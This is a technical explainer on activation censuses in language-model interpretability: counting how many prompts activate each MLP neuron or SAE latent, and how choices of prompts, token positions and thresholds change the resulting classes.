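# Activation censuses: sorting neurons and MLP units by how many prompts activate them

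## Neurons, activations and what a census counts

An activation census sorts the internal units of a neural network by how many prompts activate them, from none to all. Researchers run many prompts through the network and record which units respond to each one. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines a network's internal computations as well as its outputs. For a language model, the units are either neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks or the units of a second network that researchers train on the model's activations. The counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret without some knowledge of both kinds of unit.

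### The MLP block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to that vector twice. Attention adds information from other positions, and then the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, adds the result of a computation on that position alone. Researchers call the vector the residual stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as a running sum. Apart from some rescaling steps, the state after any layer equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far.

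Each MLP block has a wide hidden layer, and each coordinate of that layer is one MLP neuron. The block's output is a sum over these neurons:

MLP(x) = a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + … + aₙ(x)·vₙ + b

Here x is the state at one token position, aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i (a single number), vᵢ is that neuron's output vector, and b is a constant that many models don't have. The output vectors don't change after training, so only the activations vary from one input to the next. A neuron with activation 3 adds three times its output vector to the running state, and a neuron with activation 0 adds nothing.

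Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret the block as a kind of memory. Each neuron's input weights detect a pattern in the text, and its output vector is what the model retrieves when the pattern is present. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and showed experts the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The experts found at least one recognisable pattern for every sampled neuron, such as text ending in "substitutes" for a neuron in the first layer and passages about television shows for one in the last. This result covers only the strongest activations, whereas a census usually counts weak and strong activations equally, so a neuron with a clear pattern in its top 25 fragments can still have a high count.

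It matters where in the block one measures activations. The nonlinear function in the hidden layer acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the individual coordinates meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis, because one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and have an identical model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) measured the difference in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for the smallest set of units that reproduces the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets taken from the hidden layer were about 100 times smaller than those taken from the block's output.

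### Plain and gated neurons

In a plain MLP, a neuron multiplies the state by one set of input weights wᵢ, adds a constant cᵢ, and passes the result through a nonlinear function:

aᵢ(x) = σ(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

When σ is ReLU, it keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so a neuron is off when its output is exactly zero and on otherwise. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU that can output small negative values, so a census of GELU neurons has to define "off".

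A gated MLP has two sets of input weights for each neuron and multiplies the results:

aᵢ(x) = SiLU(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

SiLU, also known as Swish, is another smoothed version of ReLU. It multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. SwiGLU multiplies two factors, and the first, which uses SiLU, is the gate. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) describes SwiGLU and variants that use other functions for the gate. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making gated MLP blocks more efficient to run, SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted gated design in language models and is used in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral.

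The second factor can have either sign, which complicates counting. If the gate input is 2 and the second projection is −1.5, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −2.64 and the neuron strongly subtracts its output vector from the state. If the gate input is −2 and the second projection is −3, the activation is positive, at about 0.72. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting such neurons, therefore records the four combinations of signs separately.

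### SAE latents

The other unit that censuses count comes from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network that takes an activation vector from the model, rewrites it as a few active units out of a large stock, and rebuilds the vector from those units. Its units are SAE latents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

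where x is now the vector from the model, fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i, and dᵢ is the direction that the latent contributes. During training, one penalty falls on errors in the rebuilt vector and another on the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues took a small transformer with 512 MLP neurons and trained SAEs of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors.

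The equation has the same form as the MLP block's, so one procedure can count both neurons and latents. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues did this with a single matrix of tokens by units in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They found that neurons and latents scored in a similar range on a standard set of interpretability tests.

Latents do have a practical advantage in a census. In the design of Bricken and colleagues, a ReLU produces fᵢ(x), so an inactive latent has a value of exactly zero. However, the SAE only approximates the model. In the middle layers that Ye and colleagues examined, the SAE accounted for about 70% of the variance in the activations of Gemma-2-2B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. A census of latents leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. It also depends on where the SAE was attached, since researchers train SAEs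 on the hidden layer, the block's output and the residual stream.

### The table of units and prompts

A census produces a table with one row per unit and one column per prompt. Each cell is 1 if the unit is active on that prompt and 0 otherwise. The invented example below has five units and six prompts.

| Unit | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Prompt count | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
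| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | non-activated |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | specific |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | partially shared |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | broadly shared |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | all-shared |
| Active units | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | | |

The sum of a row is the unit's prompt count, and it determines the class:

- A non-activated unit is active on no prompt in the set.
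- A specific unit is active on one prompt only or, where the prompts come in groups such as languages, on prompts of one group only.
- A partially shared unit is active on several prompts but not all, up to a cut-off if the census has a broadly shared class.
- A broadly shared unit is active on most prompts but not all (here, on more than half).
- An all-shared unit is active on every prompt in the set.

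All five labels depend on the prompts used. Unit A might respond to a seventh prompt, so "non-activated" is a weaker description than "dead", the usual word for a unit that never activates on a large and varied body of text.

The sum of a column is the number of units that one prompt activates. Geva and colleagues measured this on 4,000 text fragments and found that a typical fragment activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000.

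The two kinds of sum constrain each other because both add up the same cells. If 30% of a layer's units are active on each of ten prompts, the average prompt count must be 3. That average fits a layer where the same 30% of units are active every time and the rest never are, which makes every unit either all-shared or non-activated. It also fits a layer where every unit is active on exactly three prompts, which makes them all partially shared. The two layers have identical column sums, so they can't be told apart by how many units each prompt activates.

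The row sums also lose information, since two units can each be active on three prompts but share none of them, so the full table is worth keeping. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of table to find neurons that are never active, always active, or identical to one another on the sample, and finding the identical ones requires the full rows.

### Specific triggers or distributed coding

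People run these censuses mostly because of an older question about how networks represent things. A model may have units with specific triggers, such as a unit that is active on French text and silent otherwise. Or it may use distributed coding, representing a feature of the input by a pattern over many units, none of which is reserved for that feature. Finding a large share of specific units seems to support the first possibility, and finding a large share of shared units the second, though whether such counts show how a model represents features is open to dispute.

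Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features, are one reason for the dispute. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a census with one Korean prompt and no citations, dialogue or HTTP requests, this neuron could well count as specific. If the prompts included all four kinds of text, it would probably count as partially shared. The prompt count would not show in either case that the triggers are unrelated.

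The best-known explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in toy networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. A neuron may then help represent several features, each of which may involve several neurons.

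Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four features, which are equally common, never present together, and each predict a different next token. The model's cross-entropy loss (its average prediction error) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

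A unit's activity also doesn't show whether the model depends on it. Researchers test this with ablation, in which they fix the unit's activation at a constant and see what the model then does worse. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a body of text. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed this average from 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the model.

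For all-shared units, the choice between mean and zero ablation can decide the outcome. If a unit's activation stays close to 5 on every prompt, mean ablation hardly changes anything. Zero ablation removes a constant contribution that later layers receive on every prompt, so it may do a lot of damage even though the unit's activation doesn't distinguish one prompt from another.

Ablation can also show how few of the active units a task needs. In the verb experiment, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, with all other MLP neurons held at their average values. By comparison, Geva and colleagues had counted hundreds of active neurons in every layer of a different, smaller model.

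### Four decisions behind every count

Before the table can exist, the person running the census has to settle four things:

- Prompts: which texts go in, how many there are, and whether they form groups.
- Positions: a prompt has many tokens and a unit has an activation at each of them, so a rule must reduce these to one cell. Taking the last token only is one rule; counting the unit as active if it responds anywhere in the prompt is another.
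- Threshold: how large an activation must be to earn a 1, and which quantity it applies to.
- Class boundaries: how many prompts separate one class from the next.

*CSP-Atlas* (2026), a study of a small transformer for Python code, shows what a full statement looks like. The recording covers the last token only, a unit counts as active if the absolute value of its activation exceeds a set level, and it stays in the record if it is active on at least a set percentage of 50 variations of the prompt. (The units there are coordinates of the MLP block's output, not MLP neurons in the sense used here.)

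Published papers define an active neuron differently. *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024), a census of multilingual models, counts a neuron as active when its activation at the last token is above zero. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), which studies models that process speech, uses the sign of the gate and reports the fraction of positions where the gate is positive. The neuron in the earlier example, with a negative gate and an activation of +0.72, counts as active under the first rule but not the second.

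Wang and colleagues found that the shares of their classes varied with the task, the number of languages, the token positions examined and the model. They did not compare these effects on a common scale, so their results do not establish that these decisions matter more than the choice of model. Sometimes a decision makes little difference. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), on networks that play video games, compares two rules for calling a unit alive, one based on its average output and the other on how often it switches on. In 54 training runs on the game Breakout, the rules gave the same count 48 times and never differed by more than 10 units. The paper still advises against comparing counts made with different rules or on different inputs.

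## Choosing the prompts and the positions to record

### Building the prompt set

A prompt set for a census usually mixes several kinds of text, such as prose in a few languages, computer code, mathematics and dialogue. The proportions matter because a unit's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in the groups:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the share of the prompts that belong to group i, and rᵢ is the share of that group's prompts on which the unit is active. A unit that is active on all French text and nothing else scores 5% if French makes up 5% of the set and 50% if French makes up half of it, although the unit is the same. Adding one more French prompt to the half-French set would raise the score above 50% and move the unit into the broadly shared class.

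A census should therefore report each unit's rate separately for every group. Readers who want a different mixture can then weight the groups themselves.

To measure how often a unit is active in ordinary use, it makes sense to sample prompts in proportion to how common each kind of text is. However, this leaves very few prompts for rare groups. If 0.5% of 1,000 prompts are in Swahili, only five prompts represent the whole language. It's usually better to collect equal numbers of prompts from each group, then weight the results by how common each group is.

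The groups should also differ in only one respect. If all the French prompts are recipes and all the English ones are news reports, a unit that responds to recipes will seem to respond to French. Using translations of the same texts avoids this.

Duplicated text inflates prompt counts. If 20 prompts contain the same cookie notice, a unit that responds only to cookie notices gets a count of 20 and looks partially shared. Differences in prompt length can also distort comparisons between groups, because a longer prompt gives every unit more chances to respond. The simplest fix is to cut all prompts to the same number of tokens. Matching word counts isn't enough, because the same sentence can take many more tokens in one language than in another.

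### 473 active latents out of 8,192

Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, ran a census on a narrow prompt set because they were looking for SAE latents that respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They sampled 1,500 prompts from three collections of harmful requests, ran them through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on activations from the attention part of the first layer. They kept 473 latents (5.8%) as active and discarded the rest as dead.

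"Dead" latents here are, unusually, those with a mean activation below 0.005 over all tokens, so a discarded latent may well have fired. For example, a latent with an activation of 2 on 0.2% of tokens has a mean of 0.004 and is discarded, while one with an activation of 0.05 on 20% of tokens has a mean of 0.01 and is kept. Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that the discarded latents may include useful ones.

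The latents Aswal and Hudelot kept also reflect the make-up of the prompt set. They classed 339 of the 473 as "junk", meaning these responded mainly to punctuation, common words or boilerplate. One responded most strongly to the word "here", always in the opening phrase that all the prompts shared. All but three of the other 134 responded strongly to prompts about illegal and dangerous activities. Aswal and Hudelot attribute this to the many prompt labels in that category.

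A wider prompt set could have raised or lowered the figure of 473. Some discarded latents might have responded to French or Python often enough to pass the cut-off. But a latent that responds only to the shared opening phrase would have had a lower mean if most prompts lacked that phrase. If its mean was 0.02 on the original prompts, and those prompts supplied a tenth of the tokens in the wider set, its mean would fall to 0.002 and it would count as dead.

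The SAE's training data limit what such a test could find. The SAE was trained on the same harmful prompts, so its latents were unlikely to represent French or Python. Training a new SAE on varied text would give different latents, and the share of active ones might also be quite different.

Aswal and Hudelot ran one test on other text, using a rule that blocks a prompt if any of the 134 latents passes a high threshold on any token. The rule blocked 92.8% of the harmful prompts in a new test set, but also 91.2% of 250 ordinary prompts. This doesn't mean that each latent responds equally to both kinds, because if the latents fired independently, each would need to fire on only about 1.8% of ordinary prompts for the rule to block 91.2% of them. Still, at least some of the latents picked out on harmful prompts also respond to harmless ones, which a census of harmful prompts alone could not have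 shown.

### Last token, any token or share of tokens

The last-token rule and the any-token rule (active anywhere in the prompt) both give each unit a 1 or a 0 for each prompt. A third option is to record the share of the prompt's tokens on which the unit is active.

If a unit fires on 1% of tokens, independently of what happened on earlier tokens, the chance that it never fires in a prompt of n tokens is 0.99ⁿ. The chance that it fires at least once is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% at 69 tokens and reaches 63% at 100 tokens and 99.3% at 500.

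Another unit, Y, might also fire on 1% of tokens overall, but on every token of one prompt in 100 and nowhere else. A unit that responds to French text would behave this way if one prompt in 100 were French.

| Rule | X, 100-token prompts | X, 500-token prompts | Y, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 1% of prompts | 1% of prompts | 1% of prompts |
| Any token | 63% of prompts | 99.3% of prompts | 1% of prompts |
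| Share of tokens, averaged over prompts | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The any-token rule thus classifies X as broadly shared, although X is rarely active. With 100 prompts of 500 tokens each, X has about a 50% chance of activating at least once in all 100 and so counting as all-shared.

The last-token rule has the opposite problem. With 100 prompts, X has a 37% chance of never being active at the last position and about the same chance of being active there exactly once, so it would often count as non-activated or specific even though it has no preference for any prompt. A unit that counts as specific under this rule needs another test on new prompts of the same kind before anyone concludes that it has a specific trigger.

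The average share of tokens doesn't separate X from Y either, but the shares for individual prompts do. X has a share near 1% in every long prompt, while Y has 100% in one prompt and 0% in the rest.

Real units fall between these extremes. If a unit fires on 1% of tokens, in runs of ten that begin at random, it is active in about 10% of 100-token prompts and 40% of 500-token prompts. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates chosen latents, distinguishes "local" latents, which respond sharply to single tokens, from "global" ones, whose activity can extend over a whole paragraph. It sorts 205 latents by this property, by activation rate and by the variety of words that trigger them, with three levels for each. Each of the 27 combinations contains at least two latents, so you can't tell from a latent's activation rate whether its activity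 is clustered. *BlockFFN* (2025), a paper on faster language models, uses the term "activation locality" for the similarity between neighbouring tokens' activation patterns. Counts per token and counts per stretch of text differ less when this similarity is higher.

The last-token rule takes few resources, doesn't depend directly on prompt length, and records the state from which the model predicts its next token. Wang and colleagues used it in their census of the multilingual model BLOOMZ. But it ignores activations at earlier tokens, and its results depend on which token comes last. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) found that the number of active neurons varied widely between tokens in a model they had trained to use few neurons. Fragments such as "doesn" and "couldn", which make the next token easy to predict, activated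 the fewest neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. If the code prompts in a census end in brackets and the prose prompts end in nouns, some of the difference between the groups will come from the endings.

A census can also record activations on text that the model generates. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Soft Reasoning*, which presents a method for getting more varied answers from a model. They recorded activations on the first five tokens of 200 answers to a single question. Their method raised the activation rate by roughly 3–4% in nearly all layers compared with ordinary sampling. These figures describe how activity varies between answers to one prompt. A census of generated text should save the text, because a second run with random sampling would produce different tokens and counts.

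### How the set of used units grows

Under the any-token rule, each additional token can add units to the set activated so far but can't remove any. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh et al., 2023) measures how fast this set grows using aggregated sparsity, the share of neurons that haven't activated on any of the first t tokens of a text. In OPT-6.7B, an older model with ReLU neurons, about 50% of the neurons still hadn't activated after 150 tokens of Wikipedia text.

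This is far more than we would expect by chance. If each neuron in a layer is inactive on a share s of tokens and all fire independently, the expected share of unused neurons after t tokens is sᵗ. The MLP activations in OPT-6.7B are about 97% zeros, so at that rate about 1% of neurons would be unused after 150 tokens (0.97¹⁵⁰). Mirzadeh and colleagues made this comparison for two individual layers and concluded that the model reuses neurons it has already activated. They also stopped the model from using new neurons for stretches of up to a few dozen tokens, and its predictions got only slightly worse. When they chose the permitted neurons at random, the predictions got much worse.

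A weakness of the comparison with chance is that it assumes all neurons in a layer are equally active. If half of them never fired and the other half fired independently on 6% of tokens, the average would still be 3%, and about 50% of the neurons would be unused after 150 tokens, as observed, without any tendency to reuse neurons within a text. This is plausible, since other researchers have found many dead neurons in OPT models. Repeating the measurement with one token from each of 150 different texts would distinguish the two explanations. If more neurons become active, the original text was activating a limited set of neurons specific to it.

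In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer and compared how many neurons were active for single tokens, sequences of 512 tokens, and batches of 16 sequences.

| Layer | One token | 512-token sequence | 16 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
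| Sixth | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

Of these three layers, the first has the most active neurons per token but by far the fewest per batch, so the choice of rule reverses the ranking. Neurons that are active in any of the 16 sequences are active in an average of 14.7 of them in the first layer and 9.4 in the fifth (the third column divided by the fourth, times 16). Different texts therefore activate nearly the same neurons in the first layer but partly different ones in the fifth.

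Wild and Anderson also measured how often a neuron fires in a sequence that activates it at least once. The median was 13.5% of tokens in the first layer (about 69 of 512) and 0.5% in the fifth (two to three of 512). An any-token census records a 1 for the sequence whether the neuron fires on two tokens or 69.

In *Polar Sparsity*, Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) measured how the set of activated neurons grows across texts in the much larger OPT-66B. They processed many sequences in parallel, one token from each at a time, and counted the neurons that at least one of those tokens activated. Even with many sequences, the set stayed small in the early layers, where a single token activates under 1% of the neurons on average, but it grew much larger in the deeper layers. A census that pools all layers will hide this difference, so counts are worth reporting by layer as well as by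 group.

### First tokens, templates and padding

Some positions, most importantly the opening tokens, can distort a census even if one chooses the prompts carefully. In most current language models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so if all the prompts begin with the same tokens, the activations at those positions are identical in every prompt, apart from rounding. Under the any-token rule, every unit that is active in the shared opening then counts as all-shared, whatever it does on the rest of the text.

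Many models add a special token at the start of each text, and chat models also wrap the user's message in a fixed template. If the template puts 30 tokens before the message, a unit like X has a 26% chance of being active on at least one of them. The template alone would put about a quarter of such units in the all-shared class.

Even with the special token removed, the opening positions can distort the count. Cetin and colleagues recorded about a million tokens and found that the first tokens of a sequence activated far more neurons than later ones, with the number falling exponentially. They suggest that the model does more computation where it has no earlier text to use. A practical solution is to exclude the opening positions, for example by running the model on 128 tokens of text and recording only the last 64.

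Templates also affect the last-token rule, because the final token is usually a marker that opens the model's turn and is the same for every prompt. This removes differences in the final token between groups, but units that respond to the marker itself may be active on every prompt. *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains* (2025) hypothesizes that the activation patterns of two sequences grow more alike as their identical opening gets longer, so a template with a long opening may make the patterns more similar still. For a chat model, it is sensible to use its normal template for all groups, then repeat the census on part of the set without it to find the units whose class changes with the template.

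Padding can also cause errors. To run several prompts at once, software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. The attention mask stops the real tokens from using the padding, but the MLP blocks still compute activations at the padded positions. If the code doesn't exclude these positions, a unit that responds to padding appears active on every padded prompt. If the padding is on the right, code that takes the last column as the last token will read a padding position for every prompt except the longest. One can check for these errors by running a few prompts individually and comparing the results with those from the batch.

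### How many prompts are enough

A unit with a prompt count of zero may simply be rare. If it is active on a share p of all prompts of some kind, the chance of seeing no activation in N independent prompts is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

A unit that activates on none of 100 prompts could still be active on up to 3% of prompts in general. With 10,000 prompts, this bound falls to 0.03%. The bound applies to each group separately, so if only 500 of the 10,000 prompts are French, the bound for French is 0.6%. It also assumes that the prompts are a random sample from a larger body of text, so it doesn't apply to a few dozen prompts that someone wrote by hand.

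The bound applies to a single unit, but a census covers many. If 20,000 units are each active on 0.03% of prompts, about 1,000 of them will show no activity in a sample of 10,000 prompts.

Using the number of tokens as N can make the bound much too small, because tokens from one document share a language, a topic and a style, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. *BitSparse* (2026), a paper on storing activations compactly, measured how many activations are zero in a pretrained model on 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens. A unit that never activated would have a bound of 0.0003% if all 1,048,576 tokens were independent, and about 1.2% if only the 256 sequences were. The second figure is the relevant one for a unit that responds to Hungarian text, since the sample may contain no Hungarian, while the first is closer to the truth for a unit that responds to a comma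 wherever it appears.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports activation rates for the first encoder layer of T5, an older Google model, over 800 examples of 512 tokens each. About 93.5% of the neurons fired on less than 10% of tokens, but every neuron fired at least once. The least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four out of 409,600. A random sample of 80 of the 800 examples would miss all four tokens about two times in three if they were in different examples, and nine times in ten if they were all in the same one.

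A small sample can still be enough for some purposes. Wild and Anderson found that about 30% of their model's neurons were silent on a single batch of 8,192 tokens early in training. The batch contained only 16 sequences, so the bound on how often a silent neuron might be active was about 17% of sequences. Even so, fixing those neurons at zero for the rest of training made no statistical difference to accuracy, although the model could adjust to their loss during that time. Fixing the same number of random neurons at zero made performance collapse.

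### Storing the results

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. A table with one bit per neuron per prompt takes about 573 MB for 10,000 prompts, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. If the prompts have 500 tokens each, recording one bit per neuron per token increases this to about 287 GB, and storing the activations themselves as 16-bit numbers takes about 4.6 TB.

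Keeping running counts takes less space. The program processes a batch of prompts, adds 1 to the counter of each active unit, and discards the activations. One 32-bit counter per neuron takes 1.8 MB, so 20 groups with three counting rules need about 110 MB. However, the counters keep only the row sums of the full table, and researchers must choose the threshold in advance unless the program keeps separate counters for each one.

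A good compromise for most censuses is to store, for each neuron and prompt, the number of tokens on which the neuron was active. At 16 bits per entry, this takes about 9.2 GB for 10,000 prompts. These counts give both the any-token result and the share of tokens. Storing the last-token result as well takes another 573 MB.

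## Deciding when a unit counts as active

The threshold is easy to choose for ReLU neurons because an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. If a ReLU neuron is inactive at every position of every prompt, deleting it doesn't change the model's output on those prompts.

GELU and SiLU don't guarantee exact zeros. SiLU multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so an input of −2 gives about −0.24 and an input of −5 gives about −0.03. Its lowest value is about −0.28, and GELU's is about −0.17. These outputs are small, but they still reach the rest of the model. Methods that rely on exact zeros therefore don't carry over directly to current language models, as Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*.

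One option is to count a neuron as active if its activation is above zero, as Wang and colleagues did. For a plain GELU or SiLU neuron, this only tests whether the input to the nonlinear function is positive. An activation of 0.005 then counts as active and one of −0.28 as inactive, although the second contributes over 50 times as much.

Small negative activations can also add up. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.2, and their output vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. Their combined contribution has a length of about 20, compared with 5 for a single neuron with an activation of 5. Neurons counted as non-activated can therefore still affect the output of these models. Ablation can test whether they do, and Wang and colleagues tried it on the non-activated neurons of BLOOMZ.

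### Signs in gated neurons

Signs matter more in gated neurons, whose activations can be large and negative. For example, a gate input of 2 and a second projection of −3 give an activation of about −5.28. The neuron counts as active if the census uses the gate's sign and inactive if it requires a positive product, even though the neuron subtracts more than five times its output vector from the state. The table compares this case with the other three combinations of signs.

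| Gate input | Second projection | Activation | Gate above zero | Activation above zero | Absolute activation above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | active | active | active |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | active | inactive | active |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | inactive | active | inactive |

Requiring a positive activation is hard to justify here, because the sign is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of all the weights in a neuron's second projection and of its output vector reverses the sign of its activation, but the neuron's contribution stays the same, and so does the text the model produces. A neuron that was above zero on 30% of prompts would then be above zero on the other 70%.

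The gate test doesn't have this problem, but it ignores the second projection. A neuron with a gate input of 2 and a second projection of 0.01 counts as active even though its activation is only 0.018. Zhu and colleagues used this test on a LLaMA model, so the higher activation rate they report for their method means that more gates were positive, but the neurons may not have contributed more.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines positive and negative activations in Gemma 3 4B, a model whose MLPs use a GELU gate. (A transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active units at a time.) The paper plots the activations of one neuron in layer 22, which cluster tightly around zero with long tails on both sides. Large positive and large negative activations are about equally common, and the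 gate is positive in both cases.

Large activations with a negative gate are uncommon, as one would expect from the shape of GELU. When the gate input is negative, GELU's output is never larger than 0.17 in absolute value, so an absolute activation of 5 would need a second projection of about 30.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also derive what each sign responds to. When the gate input is large, GELU barely changes it, so the activation is roughly the product of two projections:

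aᵢ(x) ≈ (gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

The change in x that raises this product fastest is

(uᵢ·x) gᵢ + (gᵢ·x) uᵢ

If the two projections are similar in size, this points along uᵢ + gᵢ when both are positive and along uᵢ − gᵢ when only the gate projection is positive. These two directions are nearly perpendicular in the surveyed models, so a neuron can respond to two unrelated patterns, adding its output vector for one and subtracting it for the other. The average directions for 300 sampled neurons from three layers roughly matched this prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one per sign, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units.

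How the census treats negative activations can change a neuron's class. A neuron might have large positive activations on French text, large negative ones on Python code, and almost none elsewhere. If only positive activations count, it is specific to French. If absolute values count, it is partially shared. If the census records the signs separately, it counts as two units, one specific to French and one to Python. The last option keeps the most information, and one can still add the two rows together afterwards.

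Some small activations are also worth recording. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose weights correspond closely to the word "again". When both of its factors were positive, they found no obvious pattern in the text. When both were negative, the activations were much smaller, but the largest often occurred where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". A threshold that keeps only large activations would miss this pattern. This is one neuron, chosen to demonstrate a tool, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are.

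### Comparing the thresholds

The table lists the main ways to set a threshold, including top-k, which Shabalin and Piotrowski used. The percentages are examples.

| Threshold | A unit is active when | What the census misses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | its activation is above 0 | negative contributions, and the difference between tiny and large positive ones |
| Fixed value | its absolute activation exceeds a value used for all units | activity in layers where activations are generally small |
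| Own percentile | its activation exceeds the 95th percentile of its own activations | differences in activation rate between units |
| Share of maximum | its activation exceeds 10% of its own highest value | ordinary activity in units with one extreme value |
| Contribution length | its absolute activation times the length of its output vector exceeds a set value | whether later layers use the contribution |
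| Top-k | it is among the k largest absolute activations in its layer at that token | differences between tokens in how many units are active |
| Top-p | it belongs to the smallest set of units that holds a share p of the layer's total absolute activation | small contributions, and differences in the layer's overall activity |

A fixed threshold makes layers hard to compare when activations grow from layer to layer. In Qwen 3, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the threshold needed to select the same number of neurons rose about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones. With a fixed threshold, more neurons would count as active in the late layers, and so more would count as shared, partly because activations there are larger.

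Thresholds based on a unit's own percentile have a different flaw. If a census records activations at the last token of 100 prompts and sets each unit's threshold at the 95th percentile of those 100 values, every unit is active on five prompts and counts as partially shared, whatever the model does, unless many of the unit's activations are exactly zero. A ReLU neuron that is active on 2% of tokens, for example, has a 95th percentile of zero, so its rate stays at 2%. Percentiles work better when calculated on a large, general body of text and then applied to the census prompts. A high count then means that a unit is more active on these prompts than usual.

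A threshold set as a share of a neuron's maximum activation depends on a single observation. If a neuron's activations normally reach 8 but one opening token produces 200, a 10% threshold is 20, and the neuron counts as inactive everywhere else. Adding more text can raise the threshold but never lower it. Using the 99.9th percentile instead of the maximum makes the result less sensitive to outliers.

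Contribution length is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the state, so a neuron with a lower activation can rank higher by this measure. For example, a neuron with an activation of 4 and an output vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 2, while one with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 3 contributes a vector of length 3.

There is also a good theoretical reason to include the output vector. Doubling a gated neuron's second projection and halving its output vector leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The activation doubles, so the neuron may cross a fixed threshold, but the length of its contribution stays the same. That length still needs to be compared with the length of the state, since a contribution of length 2 matters less in a layer where the state is ten times longer. Some models also rescale the block's whole output before adding it to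 the state.

Top-k fixes the number of active units per token. Shabalin and Piotrowski set k to 32, 64 and 128, where 64 is about 0.6% of the neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Top-k handles the growth in Qwen 3 well because its threshold adapts to each layer. But it can't show that French prompts activate more neurons than English ones, because every token has the same number of active neurons.

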